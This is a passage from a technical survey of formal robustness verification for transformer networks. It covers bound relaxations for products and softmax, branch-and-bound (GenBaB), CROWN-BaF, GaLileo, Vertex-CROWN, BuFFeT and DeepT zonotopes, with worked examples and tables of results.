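| Dataset | Attention layers | Fixed planes | Tangents | Interpolation | Gain from interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| SST | 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST | 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
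| SST | 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

Interpolation had the highest average radius in all 18 settings across the three norms. It raised the average by between 0.3% (SST, one layer, ℓ1) and 10.3% (Yelp, one layer, ℓ1). The tangents had a lower average than the fixed planes in five settings, which is possible because the fixed planes are not tangents to L.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one of the two tunable verifiers had the largest certified radius in 849 of 990 comparisons, or just over 85%. (One entry in their results lists 54 wins among 50 instances, so the exact total is uncertain.) Their introduction claims something different, that their approach verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot verify. A larger radius means that the verifier can prove robustness at some perturbation sizes where the baseline fails, but the gain in radius is usually a few per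 cent. The tunable verifiers' share of wins also varied widely, from 93% on Yelp to only 45% on SST with one layer, where the fixed planes had the largest radius in 43 of 150 comparisons and the rest were ties.

Interpolation sometimes gives worse bounds than the fixed planes, even though it can reproduce them, because the optimisation problem is not convex and gradient descent can converge to worse planes.

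The tuning makes verification slower. On three-layer networks, a tunable verifier took up to 100 seconds for one instance at one perturbation size, while the baseline took up to 21 seconds. Finding each certified radius by bisection takes 15 runs, so the total is up to 25 minutes with the tunable verifier and up to about 5 minutes with the baseline.

The evidence for tuning is stronger for hidden ranges. In a separate test on three-layer networks, Huang and colleagues fixed the ℓ2 perturbation at 0.3, above the networks' average certified radius, and compared the ranges after each of the six steps that multiply varying quantities. The tuned planes gave narrower ranges than the fixed ones, and the advantage grew from layer to layer. This fits the formula for the mean gap. If the ranges of both factors are 10% narrower, the mean gap w₁w₂ of the next product shrinks by 19%, which narrows the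 ranges after it.

Huang and colleagues expect larger gains on larger models, but they tested at most three layers because of the limits of current verifiers and their GPUs. The gain in certified radius grew steadily with depth on SST but not on Yelp. They left out perturbations of more than three words because the certified radii would become too small for a useful comparison. They add that changing one word already affects every position from the second attention layer on.

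### Splitting the rectangle

In the example, tuning can't raise the lower bound above −0.5, but splitting the range of r can. If r lies between 0 and 0.5, the factors lie between 1 and 1.5 and between 0 and 0.5. One of the two lower planes on this smaller rectangle is 2r − 0.25, so f is at least −0.25. If r lies between 0.5 and 1, a lower plane is again 2r − 0.25. The upper planes are 1.5r on the lower half of the range and 2.5r − 0.5 on the upper half, and both keep f at or below zero. Together the two halves give the exact range of f, −0.25 to 0.

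Earlier verifiers mostly applied branch and bound to ReLUs. GenBaB, a framework by Shi, Jin and colleagues, extends it to other operations, including products. It first runs ordinary bound propagation and branches only if that fails. To branch, it picks a neuron that feeds a nonlinear operation, splits the neuron's range in two and keeps splitting the parts it can't yet prove.

Splitting helps a product less than it helps a ReLU, which is exactly linear on each side of a split at zero and so has no relaxation error left. A product stays curved however small the rectangle, and halving one factor's range only halves the mean gap. GenBaB also updates only the range of the neuron it splits, which avoids recomputing the others. In the example, if the range of the factor r shrinks but r + 1 keeps its range of 1 to 2, the best planes give a lower bound of −1/3 instead of −0.25.

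For a product on its own, the middle is the best place to cut. If the cut divides a range into parts of width a₁ and a₂, the total gap is proportional to a₁² + a₂², which is smallest when the two are equal. But one neuron may feed several operations, as in an LSTM, a recurrent network that multiplies stored values by varying gates, where the same neuron can enter both a product and a tanh. GenBaB therefore computes good cutting points in advance for many ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table took about 12 to 13 minutes for each LSTM or transformer model. The table takes up 800 MB for operations with two inputs and 4 MB for those with one.

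GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. A full backward pass for every candidate would take too long, so it starts from stored linear bounds at the operations that the candidate neuron feeds and goes back only to the neuron. It then replaces the neuron with linear functions of the input stored during the initial run. This loses cancellation, as the stored-function bound on f does, but a poor estimate only leads to a poor choice of split and can't produce a false proof. On a four-layer network with sine activations and no products, GenBaB verified 56 of 100 images with this estimate, compared with 9 using an older rule that ignores the remaining linear terms.

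### Results with branching

Shi, Jin and colleagues tested LSTMs, vision transformers and a benchmark from power-grid planning. For their own image models, they removed images that plain CROWN could verify or for which an attack had found a counterexample, then kept at most 100 per model. This selection partly explains the low numbers without branching. Each image had a time limit of 300 seconds. The last column gives the number of instances for which the attack found no counterexample, which is the most that any sound verifier could prove.

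| Model | No branching | Branching on ReLUs only | Branching on all operations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, handwritten digits | 82 | No ReLUs | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 32 hidden neurons | 16 | No ReLUs | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 64 hidden neurons | 9 | No ReLUs | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
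| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power-grid planning | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

On the four transformers, branching raised the total number of verified images from 22 to 242. Branching on ReLUs alone raised it to 235, so most of the gain comes from the feed-forward ReLUs. Branching on the other operations as well, which include products, division, squares, square roots and exponentials, added only seven more. On the LSTMs, which have no ReLUs, branching on products, sigmoids and tanh functions added only 11 images in total. The results don't isolate what splitting products contributes.

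A further test used three networks, each with a single self-attention layer, and 500 images of handwritten digits per network. Wei and colleagues had verified these networks in 2023 with bounds derived specially for softmax.

| Network | Wei and colleagues | No branching | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

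On the large network, the softmax bounds verified more images than linear bound propagation without branching. Even GenBaB verified fewer than half of the images on which the attack had failed. Huang and colleagues note that better softmax bounds and better product planes could be combined, since they relax different steps of the attention layer.

Branching on products needs little extra GPU memory, because GenBaB keeps the list of open subproblems in main memory and loads only as many onto the GPU as fit.

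## CROWN-BaF: stopping the backward pass at attention layers

Better planes and branching tighten the bounds on products, but a backward pass through a transformer still has to track every word of the sentence. Shi and colleagues' 2020 verifier avoids most of this tracking by using backward passes between attention layers and forward propagation inside them. Later papers call it CROWN-BaF, short for "backward and forward".

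### The algorithm step by step

The verifier receives a sentence of n words. The embeddings of t of these words may each move by up to ε, while the others stay fixed. Shi and colleagues divide the network into m sub-layers, each with n positions, one per word. Each sub-layer is a linear map, a function of one variable such as ReLU, or a step of self-attention. Only attention moves information between positions.

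The verifier works from the input to the output:

1. At the first attention layer, the queries, keys and values are linear functions of the words. The verifier stores a lower and an upper linear function of the perturbed words for each of their coordinates.
2. It encloses every product of a query coordinate and a key coordinate between two planes and inserts the stored functions by the usual forward rule. Adding up the products gives functions for each score.
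3. For softmax, it encloses each exponential between two lines, adds the exponentials, encloses the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplies it by each exponential using product planes.
4. It multiplies the attention weights by the values in the same way and adds the results. Every coordinate of the attention output now has two stored functions of the perturbed words.
5. To bound a neuron in a later sub-layer, it runs a backward pass to the nearest attention layer. There it replaces each attention output by its stored lower or upper function, depending on the sign of the coefficient. What remains is a linear function of the perturbed words, which it turns into a number.
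6. The queries, keys and values of the next attention layer get their functions from such passes, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until the verifier reaches the margin.

In step 5, the backward pass stays at the neuron's own position because the operations between two attention layers process each word separately. When several words vary, each has its own ball of radius ε. For concretization, the verifier therefore computes the dual norm of each word's coefficients, adds these norms and multiplies the total by ε.

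### What the cut loses

Between attention layers, positive and negative paths can still cancel, as in any backward pass. At the attention layer, the verifier treats each output coordinate as a separate pair of functions, even if several coordinates depend on the same quantities.

One attention weight multiplies all coordinates of a value vector. Suppose two output coordinates both equal a weight w, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero, and a full backward pass would show this because the two coefficients of w cancel. CROWN-BaF has already replaced both coordinates by the stored functions L ≤ w ≤ U, so its lower bound on the difference is L − U. This is still better than subtracting intervals, because L and U are functions of the same perturbed words and whatever they have in common cancels.

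Skip connections can cause a similar loss. A transformer adds each attention layer's input to its output, so a hidden value h reaches later layers both directly and through attention. If the attention output is −0.5h, the sum is 0.5h. A verifier that uses stored functions on both routes gets the lower bound L − 0.5U, where L and U are now the stored lower and upper functions for h. This is lower than 0.5L by half the gap between U and L. At the first attention layer the gap is zero, because h is still an exact linear function of the words.

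Shi and colleagues don't explain how CROWN-BaF handles skip connections. They write that the pass jumps from the nearest attention layer straight to the input, which suggests that it uses stored functions on both routes. They don't clarify this in their appendix comparing forward and backward bounds, where they analyse a plain feed-forward network without attention or skip connections.

### Counting the coefficients

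For a network with m sub-layers and an input of n words, a verifier that uses only backward passes needs a coefficient matrix for every pair of sub-layers and every pair of positions, or on the order of m²n² matrices. In CROWN-BaF, each backward pass stays at one position, which reduces the number to the order of m²n. The stored functions add only about mn more, so the total is smaller by a factor of about n.

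The m² in this count is a loose upper bound. A backward pass visits only the sub-layers since the last attention layer, and their number doesn't grow with the depth of the network. If there are b of them, the number of matrices is on the order of mbn, which grows linearly with depth.

The matrices also differ in size. For a sentence of 128 words with 256 coordinates each, one attention head computes 128² = 16,384 scores. From the second attention layer on, each score can depend on every word, so expressing all the scores in terms of an earlier layer takes 16,384 × 128 × 256 coefficients, or 2.1 GB as 32-bit numbers. If only one word is perturbed, the stored functions need 16,384 × 256 coefficients, or 17 MB. In both cases, the upper bounds need the same amount again.

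| Words | Scores per head | Coefficients on all words | Coefficients on one perturbed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 34 MB | 1 MB |
| 128 | 16,384 | 2.1 GB | 17 MB |
| 512 | 262,144 | 137 GB | 268 MB |

Doubling the sentence length multiplies memory use by eight if the backward pass keeps coefficients on all words, and by four if it uses stored functions, as CROWN-BaF does. Memory use still grows with the square of the sentence length in the second case because there is an attention score for every pair of words.

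The saving shrinks as more words vary. In the 128-word example, perturbing eight words requires 134 MB, and perturbing all 128 requires the full 2.1 GB. Shi and colleagues argue that t will often be small, since a change that readers don't notice may not affect many words. Images are less favourable because, if every pixel may change, so may every patch a vision transformer takes as input, and the stored functions then need coefficients for all of them.

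### Forward, backward and mixed on the same models

Shi and colleagues compared CROWN-BaF with two variants that propagate only forward or only backward. They tested sentiment classifiers for Yelp and SST, varying one word at a time. The fully backward variant took so much computation that they reduced the models' hidden sizes to a quarter of those in their main tests. The table gives the smallest certified radius over the words of a sentence, averaged over the test sentences, with the time in seconds in brackets.

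| Dataset | Norm | Forward | Backward | Mixed (CROWN-BaF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | ℓ1 | 2.122 (12.6) | 3.485 (141.4) | 3.479 (24.0) |
| Yelp | ℓ2 | 0.576 (12.4) | 0.867 (140.4) | 0.866 (26.0) |
| Yelp | ℓ∞ | 0.081 (12.6) | 0.123 (143.9) | 0.123 (26.4) |
| SST | ℓ1 | 1.545 (13.7) | 1.891 (177.6) | 1.891 (26.5) |
| SST | ℓ2 | 0.352 (12.6) | 0.419 (178.8) | 0.419 (24.3) |
| SST | ℓ∞ | 0.048 (14.6) | 0.058 (181.3) | 0.058 (24.3) |

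Stopping at the attention layers reduced the radius by at most 0.2% and made verification 5 to 7.5 times as fast. CROWN-BaF took about twice as long as the forward variant, but its radii were about 50 to 64% larger on Yelp and 20% larger on SST. In these models, nearly all the advantage of backward propagation comes from the layers between the attention steps.

This may not hold for deeper models. Shi and colleagues don't state how many layers the small models have, but the radii suggest very few. Their average ℓ2 radius on Yelp was 0.946, compared with 0.483 for the one-layer model in the main tests and 0.072 for the three-layer one. A smaller width is unlikely to explain a difference of this size. In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran CROWN-BaF on three-layer Yelp models, and reducing the width from 512 to 128 raised the average ℓ2 radius only from 0.118 to 0.137. If the small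 models have a single attention layer, the comparison can't show how the losses from several cuts add up.

### Why the radii shrink with depth

The main tests used full-size models with up to three layers. To judge the certified radii, Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and measured the distance to the closest one that changes the prediction. This distance is an upper limit on the radius that any sound verifier can certify. The values below are averages over ten test sentences of at most 32 words, with one word perturbed in the ℓ2 norm.

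| Dataset | Layers | Upper limit | CROWN-BaF | Share of the limit | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 48% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Yelp | 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 14% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Yelp | 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7% | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SST | 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 69% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SST | 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 50% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SST | 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 29% | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

It is unclear how much of this decline comes from the cuts. Each additional layer adds a cut, but it also adds products, a softmax and ReLUs, which loosen the bounds whichever way the verifier propagates them. Separating these effects would require running the fully backward variant on the same models, which Shi and colleagues didn't do.

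The true radius may also shrink with depth. The upper limit wouldn't necessarily show this, because it is based only on embeddings of real words. A point between two words may change the prediction at a much smaller distance, in which case CROWN-BaF's result is closer to the true radius than the percentages suggest.

Transformers usually normalise each vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The division can matter more than the direction of propagation, and Shi and colleagues left it out in their main tests because it is so hard to bound. The verifier must bound the squared deviations from the mean, and if a deviation can be either positive or negative, the lower bound on its square is zero. The lower bound on the standard deviation can then be close to zero, which makes the bounds on the quotient very large.

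The average ℓ2 radius on Yelp fell from 0.483 to 0.019 for one layer and from 0.149 to 0.002 for two when the division was included. The upper limit was about 15 in both cases, so there is no evidence that these models are less robust. Their accuracy was also nearly the same, 91.7% and 92.0% compared with 91.5% without the division.

### How much softmax contributes

A small calculation shows that softmax is another likely culprit. Take two words whose scores s₁ and s₂ both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The attention weight of word 1 is

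exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)),

which lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

Shi and colleagues' formulas enclose each exponential between 1 + s and 1.042s + 1.128. The sum of the two exponentials then lies between 1 and 3.30, and its reciprocal r is at most 1.303 minus 0.303 times the sum. For the product of exp(s₁) and r, the upper plane is

exp(s₁) + 0.5r − 0.5.

Forward propagation inserts the upper functions of both factors and gets 0.891s₁ − 0.152s₂ + 0.976, which has a maximum of 1.50. A backward pass replaces r first. Since exp(s₁) is also part of the sum inside r, this step reduces the coefficient of exp(s₁) from 1 to 0.848 before the pass replaces exp(s₁) with a line. The maximum falls only from 1.50 to 1.47.

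| Method | Bounds on the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Step by step, forward | 0.22 to 1.50 |
| Step by step, backward | 0.23 to 1.47 |
| Exact | 0.27 to 0.73 |

Even the trivial upper bound of 1 would be tighter. The forward pass loses some cancellation here, but most of the error comes from relaxing the exponentials, the reciprocal and the product separately.

Wider score ranges make the problem far worse. If both scores lie between −1 and 1, the same formulas give an upper bound of about 137, while the true maximum is 0.88. The linear lower bound on each exponential has to stay positive, and at s = −1 its value is only 0.01. The lower bound on the sum can therefore be as small as 0.02, which allows the reciprocal to be as large as 50. Loose bounds in earlier layers widen the score ranges, so a deeper network can have this problem even when the perturbation is small.

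### GaLileo

GaLileo replaces these steps with a single relaxation of softmax. An attention weight increases with its own score and decreases with every other score. Over a box of scores, it is therefore smallest at the corner where its own score is lowest and all others are highest, and largest at the opposite corner.

The lower plane starts from the corner where the weight is at its minimum. For each score, GaLileo computes how quickly the weight changes at that corner and how quickly it changes on average as that score alone moves across its range, then uses the smaller rate as the slope. The upper plane starts from the maximum and uses the same method. The number of calculations grows in proportion to the number of words. In the example with scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the upper plane is 0.534 + 0.197(s₁ − s₂) and the lower plane is 0.466 + 0.197(s₁ − s₂). Together they give the exact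 range of 0.27 to 0.73.

Zhang and colleagues compared GaLileo with CROWN-BaF on models with 3 to 12 layers and widths of 128 to 512. GaLileo seems to combine forward and backward propagation as CROWN-BaF does, since the procedure is similar and the running times are almost identical. The next table gives the average ℓ2 radii and times for models of width 128.

| Dataset | Layers | CROWN-BaF | GaLileo | Time, CROWN-BaF | Time, GaLileo |
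|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 3 | 0.328 | 0.337 | 5.9 s | 5.8 s |
| SST | 6 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 15.9 s | 16.0 s |
| SST | 12 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 | 53.8 s | 52.5 s |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 5.6 s | 5.5 s |
| Yelp | 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 26.8 s | 22.2 s |

The abstract claims radii up to 3.24 times larger than CROWN-BaF's, but the largest ratio in the published results is 2.91, for a six-layer Yelp model in the ℓ1 norm. On SST, the ratio never exceeds 1.38.

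A more serious problem is that the published formulas are not sound in general. Suppose s₁ lies between −1 and 0, and s₂ between 0 and 1. The attention weight of word 1 is highest at s₁ = s₂ = 0, where it equals 0.5. Both slopes of the upper plane have magnitude 0.231, so at s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 1 the plane has the value 0.5 − 2 · 0.231 = 0.038. The true weight there is 0.119, which exceeds the supposed upper bound. The proof adds up the effects of the scores one at a time, although each score's effect depends on the other scores.

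The plane's highest value over the box is still correct, but a verifier that carries the plane through later layers can produce a false proof. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) reports that the original code isn't publicly available, so it is hard to tell whether the experiments used these formulas. Until someone settles this, the larger radii are weak evidence that better softmax bounds help.

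Even if every radius is valid, the radii still shrink with depth under the one-step relaxation. Between 3 and 12 layers, GaLileo's radius on SST shrinks by a factor of 72 and CROWN-BaF's by a factor of 89.

The measurements of CROWN-BaF's running time don't depend on GaLileo's soundness. On SST, quadrupling the number of layers at width 128 made CROWN-BaF take about nine times as long, while quadrupling the width added only 10 to 33%. The running time grows faster with depth than the number of matrices would suggest, possibly because the search for the certified radius needs more steps when the radius is very small.

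Perturbing more words also took little extra time. On a three-layer Yelp model, GaLileo needed 5.5 seconds with one perturbed word and 7.1 seconds with five. The radius fell from 0.181 to 0.022, partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the words with the smallest individual radii.

### Exact softmax in a backward verifier

Vertex-CROWN, introduced by Rezazadeh and Davoodi in May 2026, offers a cleaner test of the softmax explanation. It uses backward passes to compute a range for each score and to find out how the margin depends on the attention outputs. Together with lower bounds on the values, this gives a fixed coefficient for every attention weight. For each row of attention weights, the remaining problem is to minimise

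c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c_K w_K,

where the w's are the softmax weights of K scores and each score has its own range.

This problem has an exact solution. If all scores but one are fixed, the expression only rises or only falls as that score increases, so the minimum is at a corner of the box. At that corner, the weights with the smallest coefficients have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the coefficients, the verifier checks only K + 1 corners instead of 2^K.

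Suppose the coefficients are −1, 0 and 3, and each exponentiated score lies between 1 and 2. Setting none, one, two or all three of them to 2, in this order, gives 0.67, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.67. The minimum is therefore 0.20, as we can see from the case with two:

(−1 · 2 + 0 · 2 + 3 · 1)/(2 + 2 + 1) = 0.20.

Vertex-CROWN finds the highest valid bound that any method can obtain from the coefficients and score ranges alone. It turns the scores and values into numbers at the attention layer, while CROWN-BaF keeps linear functions of the input. Vertex-CROWN therefore loses more information at this step than CROWN-BaF does, but it often gives a tighter bound than an ordinary CROWN pass that continues to the input.

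Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested both on image classifiers with one attention layer. The table gives the share of images that each method verified.

| Images | Allowed change | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
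| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |

(The shares refer to correctly classified images.)

In these models, loose softmax bounds clearly reduce precision more than stopping at the attention layer does. But the advantage of stopping depends on the size of the perturbation. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also tested models with a skip connection and ReLU layers after attention, using Fashion-MNIST clothing images. For each rival class, they computed both bounds and kept the better one. At a perturbation size of 0.02, this improved the lower bound for 99.7% of the correctly classified images and raised the share of all images verified from 5.6% to 14.0%. At 0.01, it improved the bound for only 31%. When the score ranges are narrow, softmax is closer to linear and the full pass usually does at least as well.

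Computing softmax exactly also leaves other errors. In a small test with two attention rows and a skip connection, the final bound was 0.379 too low. Ignoring the dependence between scores caused 0.228 of this gap, and minimising each row separately caused the other 0.151, because it combines worst cases that no single input produces together. CROWN-BaF similarly loses precision when it replaces attention outputs one by one.

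Wei and colleagues' 2023 softmax bounds fall between the step-by-step relaxation and the exact solution. They bound softmax in one step, with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. The bounds don't require a particular direction of propagation, and a verifier can also use them in a convex optimisation problem.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi compared these softmax bounds on isolated attention rows, without forward or backward propagation, using the same coefficients and score ranges for every method. With 16 words, the mean lower bound was −0.539 for Wei and colleagues' method, −0.460 for a reimplementation of GaLileo and −0.428 for the exact solution. They didn't compare Vertex-CROWN with CROWN-BaF, and all their networks had a single attention layer. The results therefore can't show whether, in a deep transformer, the precision gained from exact softmax bounds would still exceed the precision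 lost by cutting the backward pass more severely.

### Better product planes in CROWN-BaF

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, built directly on CROWN-BaF's code and changed the planes that bound each product. CROWN-BaF always uses the same lower plane p, although there is a second valid plane q. The larger of the two is a tighter bound, and they write it as

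p + ReLU(q − p).

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line α(q − p) gives the plane (1 − α)p + αq, the same interpolation as in the previous section. The BuFFeT method chooses α either by the area rule for ReLUs or by gradient descent on the final margin.

The area rule shouldn't be able to distinguish between the planes. It compares how far q − p can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. In the published formulas, both distances equal the product of the widths of the two factors' ranges, so they always tie. This is consistent with both planes having the same mean gap. Any gain from the rule must come from computing the ranges differently or from how the program breaks ties.

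Liu and colleagues tested ten models with one perturbed word and the ℓ1 norm, including TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. On one-layer models, their radii were close to CROWN-BaF's. On six-layer models, their radii were up to 1.8 times larger with the rule and up to 3.6 times larger with gradient descent. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. The rule sometimes gave smaller radii than CROWN-BaF, but gradient descent did so only once in 1,400 tasks.

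The rule took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as CROWN-BaF, and gradient descent took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long. On six-layer SST models, gradient descent raised the average time from 11 seconds to 974 seconds.

Loose product planes must account for part of the decline in CROWN-BaF's radii, because the gains grew with depth while the rest of the propagation stayed the same. Liu and colleagues didn't include a fully backward variant either, so none of these studies measured how much of the decline in a six-layer transformer comes from stopping the backward pass at attention layers.

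## DeepT: forward-only verification with zonotopes

CROWN-BaF loses precision at attention layers because it stores a separate pair of linear functions for every output and does not track the errors they share. DeepT, a transformer verifier from 2021, also runs forward through these layers, and uses no backward pass anywhere between the words and the output. It preserves many of the cancellations that CROWN-BaF loses because it describes all the neurons of a layer together as a *zonotope*.

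### Shared noise symbols

A zonotope represents each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of *noise symbols*, variables that range from −1 to 1 and are shared by all neurons. In the small ReLU network, x₁ lies between −2 and 2 and becomes 2e₁, while x₂ lies between −1 and 3 and becomes 1 + 2e₂. A neuron's range is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example with two quantities, a = e₁ and b = 2e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Then b ranges from −3 to 3. If a = −1, then e₁ = −1 and b must lie between −3 and −1, but separate intervals for a and b would still allow b = 3.

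Linear layers cause no loss of precision. As *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) explains, a layer with weights W turns a zonotope's coefficient matrix E into WE. This keeps the signs, which interval propagation discards, so opposite contributions from the same symbol cancel. The idea comes from affine arithmetic, which *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) adapts to neural networks to reduce the *wrapping effect*, the error that builds up from enclosing a set in a new box at every step.

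### A new symbol for every unstable ReLU

An unstable ReLU with input z between l and u lies between the parallel lines λz and λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l). The zonotope stores the line halfway between them and adds a new symbol e for the remaining distance:

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe, with μ = −λl/2.

For every z in the range, some e between −1 and 1 makes this equation true. The two lines must be parallel because the new symbol covers the same distance at every z. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GaLileo, cite this requirement as a difference between zonotope methods and CROWN-like ones. DeepZ, the 2018 zonotope verifier for feed-forward networks, uses these parallel lines.

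In the small network, h₁ and h₂ get the new symbols e₃ and e₄:

h₁ = 2.04 + 2.33e₁ + 1.17e₂ + 1.46e₃

h₂ = 5.79 − 3.86e₁ + 5.14e₂ + 3.21e₄

The symbol e₃ stands for the unknown error in h₁, which reaches the output through s₁ with coefficient −5.26 and through s₂ with coefficient +2.46. The zonotope adds these coefficients to get −2.81, so e₃ moves the output by at most 2.81. Forward linear propagation with the same parallel lines stores only a lower and an upper function for each of s₁ and s₂, so it has to allow for errors of 5.26 and 2.46 separately, or 7.72 in total.

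| Method | Lines around each unstable ReLU | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| Forward linear functions | Parallel | −65.51 to 57.52 |
| Zonotope | Parallel | −60.60 to 52.61 |
| Backsubstitution | Parallel | −60.60 to 52.61 |
| Intervals | None | −56 to 32 |
| Backsubstitution | Flat lower line | −42 to 24.29 |

The shared symbol narrows the range by 4.91 on each side, and the zonotope gives the same result as backsubstitution. Both give looser bounds than plain intervals. As under CROWN's rule, the lower lines fall below zero, to −2.92 for h₁ and −6.43 for h₂. This pushes the lower bound on s₂ below zero, so the ReLU after it becomes unstable. Backsubstitution can avoid this with flat lower lines, but a zonotope can't combine a flat lower line with the sloping upper one.

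### Why the two methods agree

The agreement between zonotopes and backsubstitution holds for any ReLU network if both use parallel lines and the same intermediate bounds. Let c be a ReLU's total coefficient in the output, after adding up all the paths. In the zonotope, the ReLU contributes c(λz + μ) + cμe. The lowest value over e is

c(λz + μ) − |c|μ.

Backsubstitution uses the lower line λz if c is positive and the upper line λz + 2μ if c is negative. Inserting either line gives the same expression. Both lines have slope λ, so the coefficient of z is also the same, and the argument repeats at the previous layer. Upper bounds follow in the same way.

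DeepZ and Fast-Lin, which runs backward with parallel lines, both compute exact ranges for the first hidden layer. They therefore draw the same lines there and get the same ranges for the second layer, and so on. Their intermediate bounds match without an extra assumption, so the two methods have the same precision on ReLU networks.

They also need about the same number of multiplications if the layers are fully connected and equally wide and every ReLU is unstable. With parallel lines, one set of coefficients gives both the lower and upper bounds.

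A zonotope can need more memory than a backward pass because it must keep a coefficient for each input and each earlier unstable ReLU, while a backward pass can discard its old coefficients at every step. With 1,000 inputs and layers of 1,000 neurons, a zonotope needs up to 10 million coefficients (40 MB) at the tenth layer, compared with 1 million for the matrix of a backward pass. Forward propagation therefore saves memory only if the verifier removes some of the noise symbols.

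### Symbols for words

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced DeepT in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*. Its main new idea is the *multi-norm zonotope*, which represents ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations directly.

Ordinary noise symbols vary independently, so they describe a box. This suits the ℓ∞ norm, but an ℓ2 ball has to be enclosed in a larger box. For a word embedding with 256 coordinates and a linear function with equal coefficients, the function's range over the box is 16 times as wide as over the ℓ2 ball, and 256 times as wide as over an ℓ1 ball of the same radius.

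A multi-norm zonotope has a second group of symbols, φ, with a joint limit on their norm:

neuron = c + a·φ + b·e, with ‖φ‖_p ≤ 1 and every e between −1 and 1.

In DeepT, a variable written as c + a·φ + b·e has the range c ± (‖a‖_q + ‖b‖₁), where ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that bounds φ. The symbols φ describe the perturbed words, and the ordinary symbols e describe the errors from nonlinear steps.

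DeepT also handles synonym attacks, in which an attacker can replace any of the words in a sentence with synonyms. A verifier can draw a box around the embeddings of each word and its synonyms and let the word vary within it. A sentence of 20 words with three choices each has about 3.5 billion variants, and one zonotope covers them all. The boxes also contain points that belong to no word, so the proof can fail even if every real variant is safe. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sentences where checking the variants one by one would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as verification.

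### Fast and Precise products

Let two factors be c₁ + p and c₂ + q, where p and q contain the noise symbols. Their product is

c₁c₂ + c₁q + c₂p + pq.

A zonotope can represent the first three terms exactly. The last term contains products of symbols, so the verifier has to find its range and replace it with a new centre and a new symbol. DeepT's Fast and Precise versions differ in how they find this range.

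The Fast version uses only bounds on |p| and |q|. If |p| is at most w₁ and |q| is at most w₂, then pq lies between −w₁w₂ and w₁w₂. The Precise version multiplies out the ordinary symbols and bounds each pair's product. The product of two different symbols lies between −1 and 1, while the square of a symbol lies in the narrower range from 0 to 1. In a dot product, the Precise version can also add up a pair's coefficients over all coordinates before taking absolute values, so some of them cancel. But it has to handle many pairs, about 12.5 million for 5,000 symbols.

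The function f = (r + 1)r − 2r, with r = ReLU(x) and x between −1 and 1, shows the difference. Here x can serve as a noise symbol itself, and the ReLU adds the symbol e:

r = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25e

(r + 1)r = 0.3125 + 0.75x + 0.375e + (0.5x + 0.25e)²

f = −0.1875 − 0.25x − 0.125e + (0.5x + 0.25e)²

The linear part of f lies between −0.5625 and 0.1875. The Fast rule bounds the square between −0.5625 and 0.5625. The Precise rule expands the square to 0.25x² + 0.25xe + 0.0625e² and bounds it between −0.25 and 0.5625.

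| Method | Range of f |
|---|---|
| Stored linear functions | −2 to 2 |
| Zonotope, Fast | −1.125 to 0.75 |
| Zonotope, Precise | −0.8125 to 0.75 |
| Backsubstitution, fixed planes | −1 to 0 |
| Backsubstitution, midpoint plane | −0.5 to 0 |
| Exact | −0.25 to 0 |

Both zonotopes keep the cancellation between the product and −2r, which stored functions lose. The remaining error in the upper bound comes from the ReLU. At x = e = −1, the zonotope allows r = −0.5, which gives f = 0.75, so no treatment of the product can lower the upper bound below 0.75.

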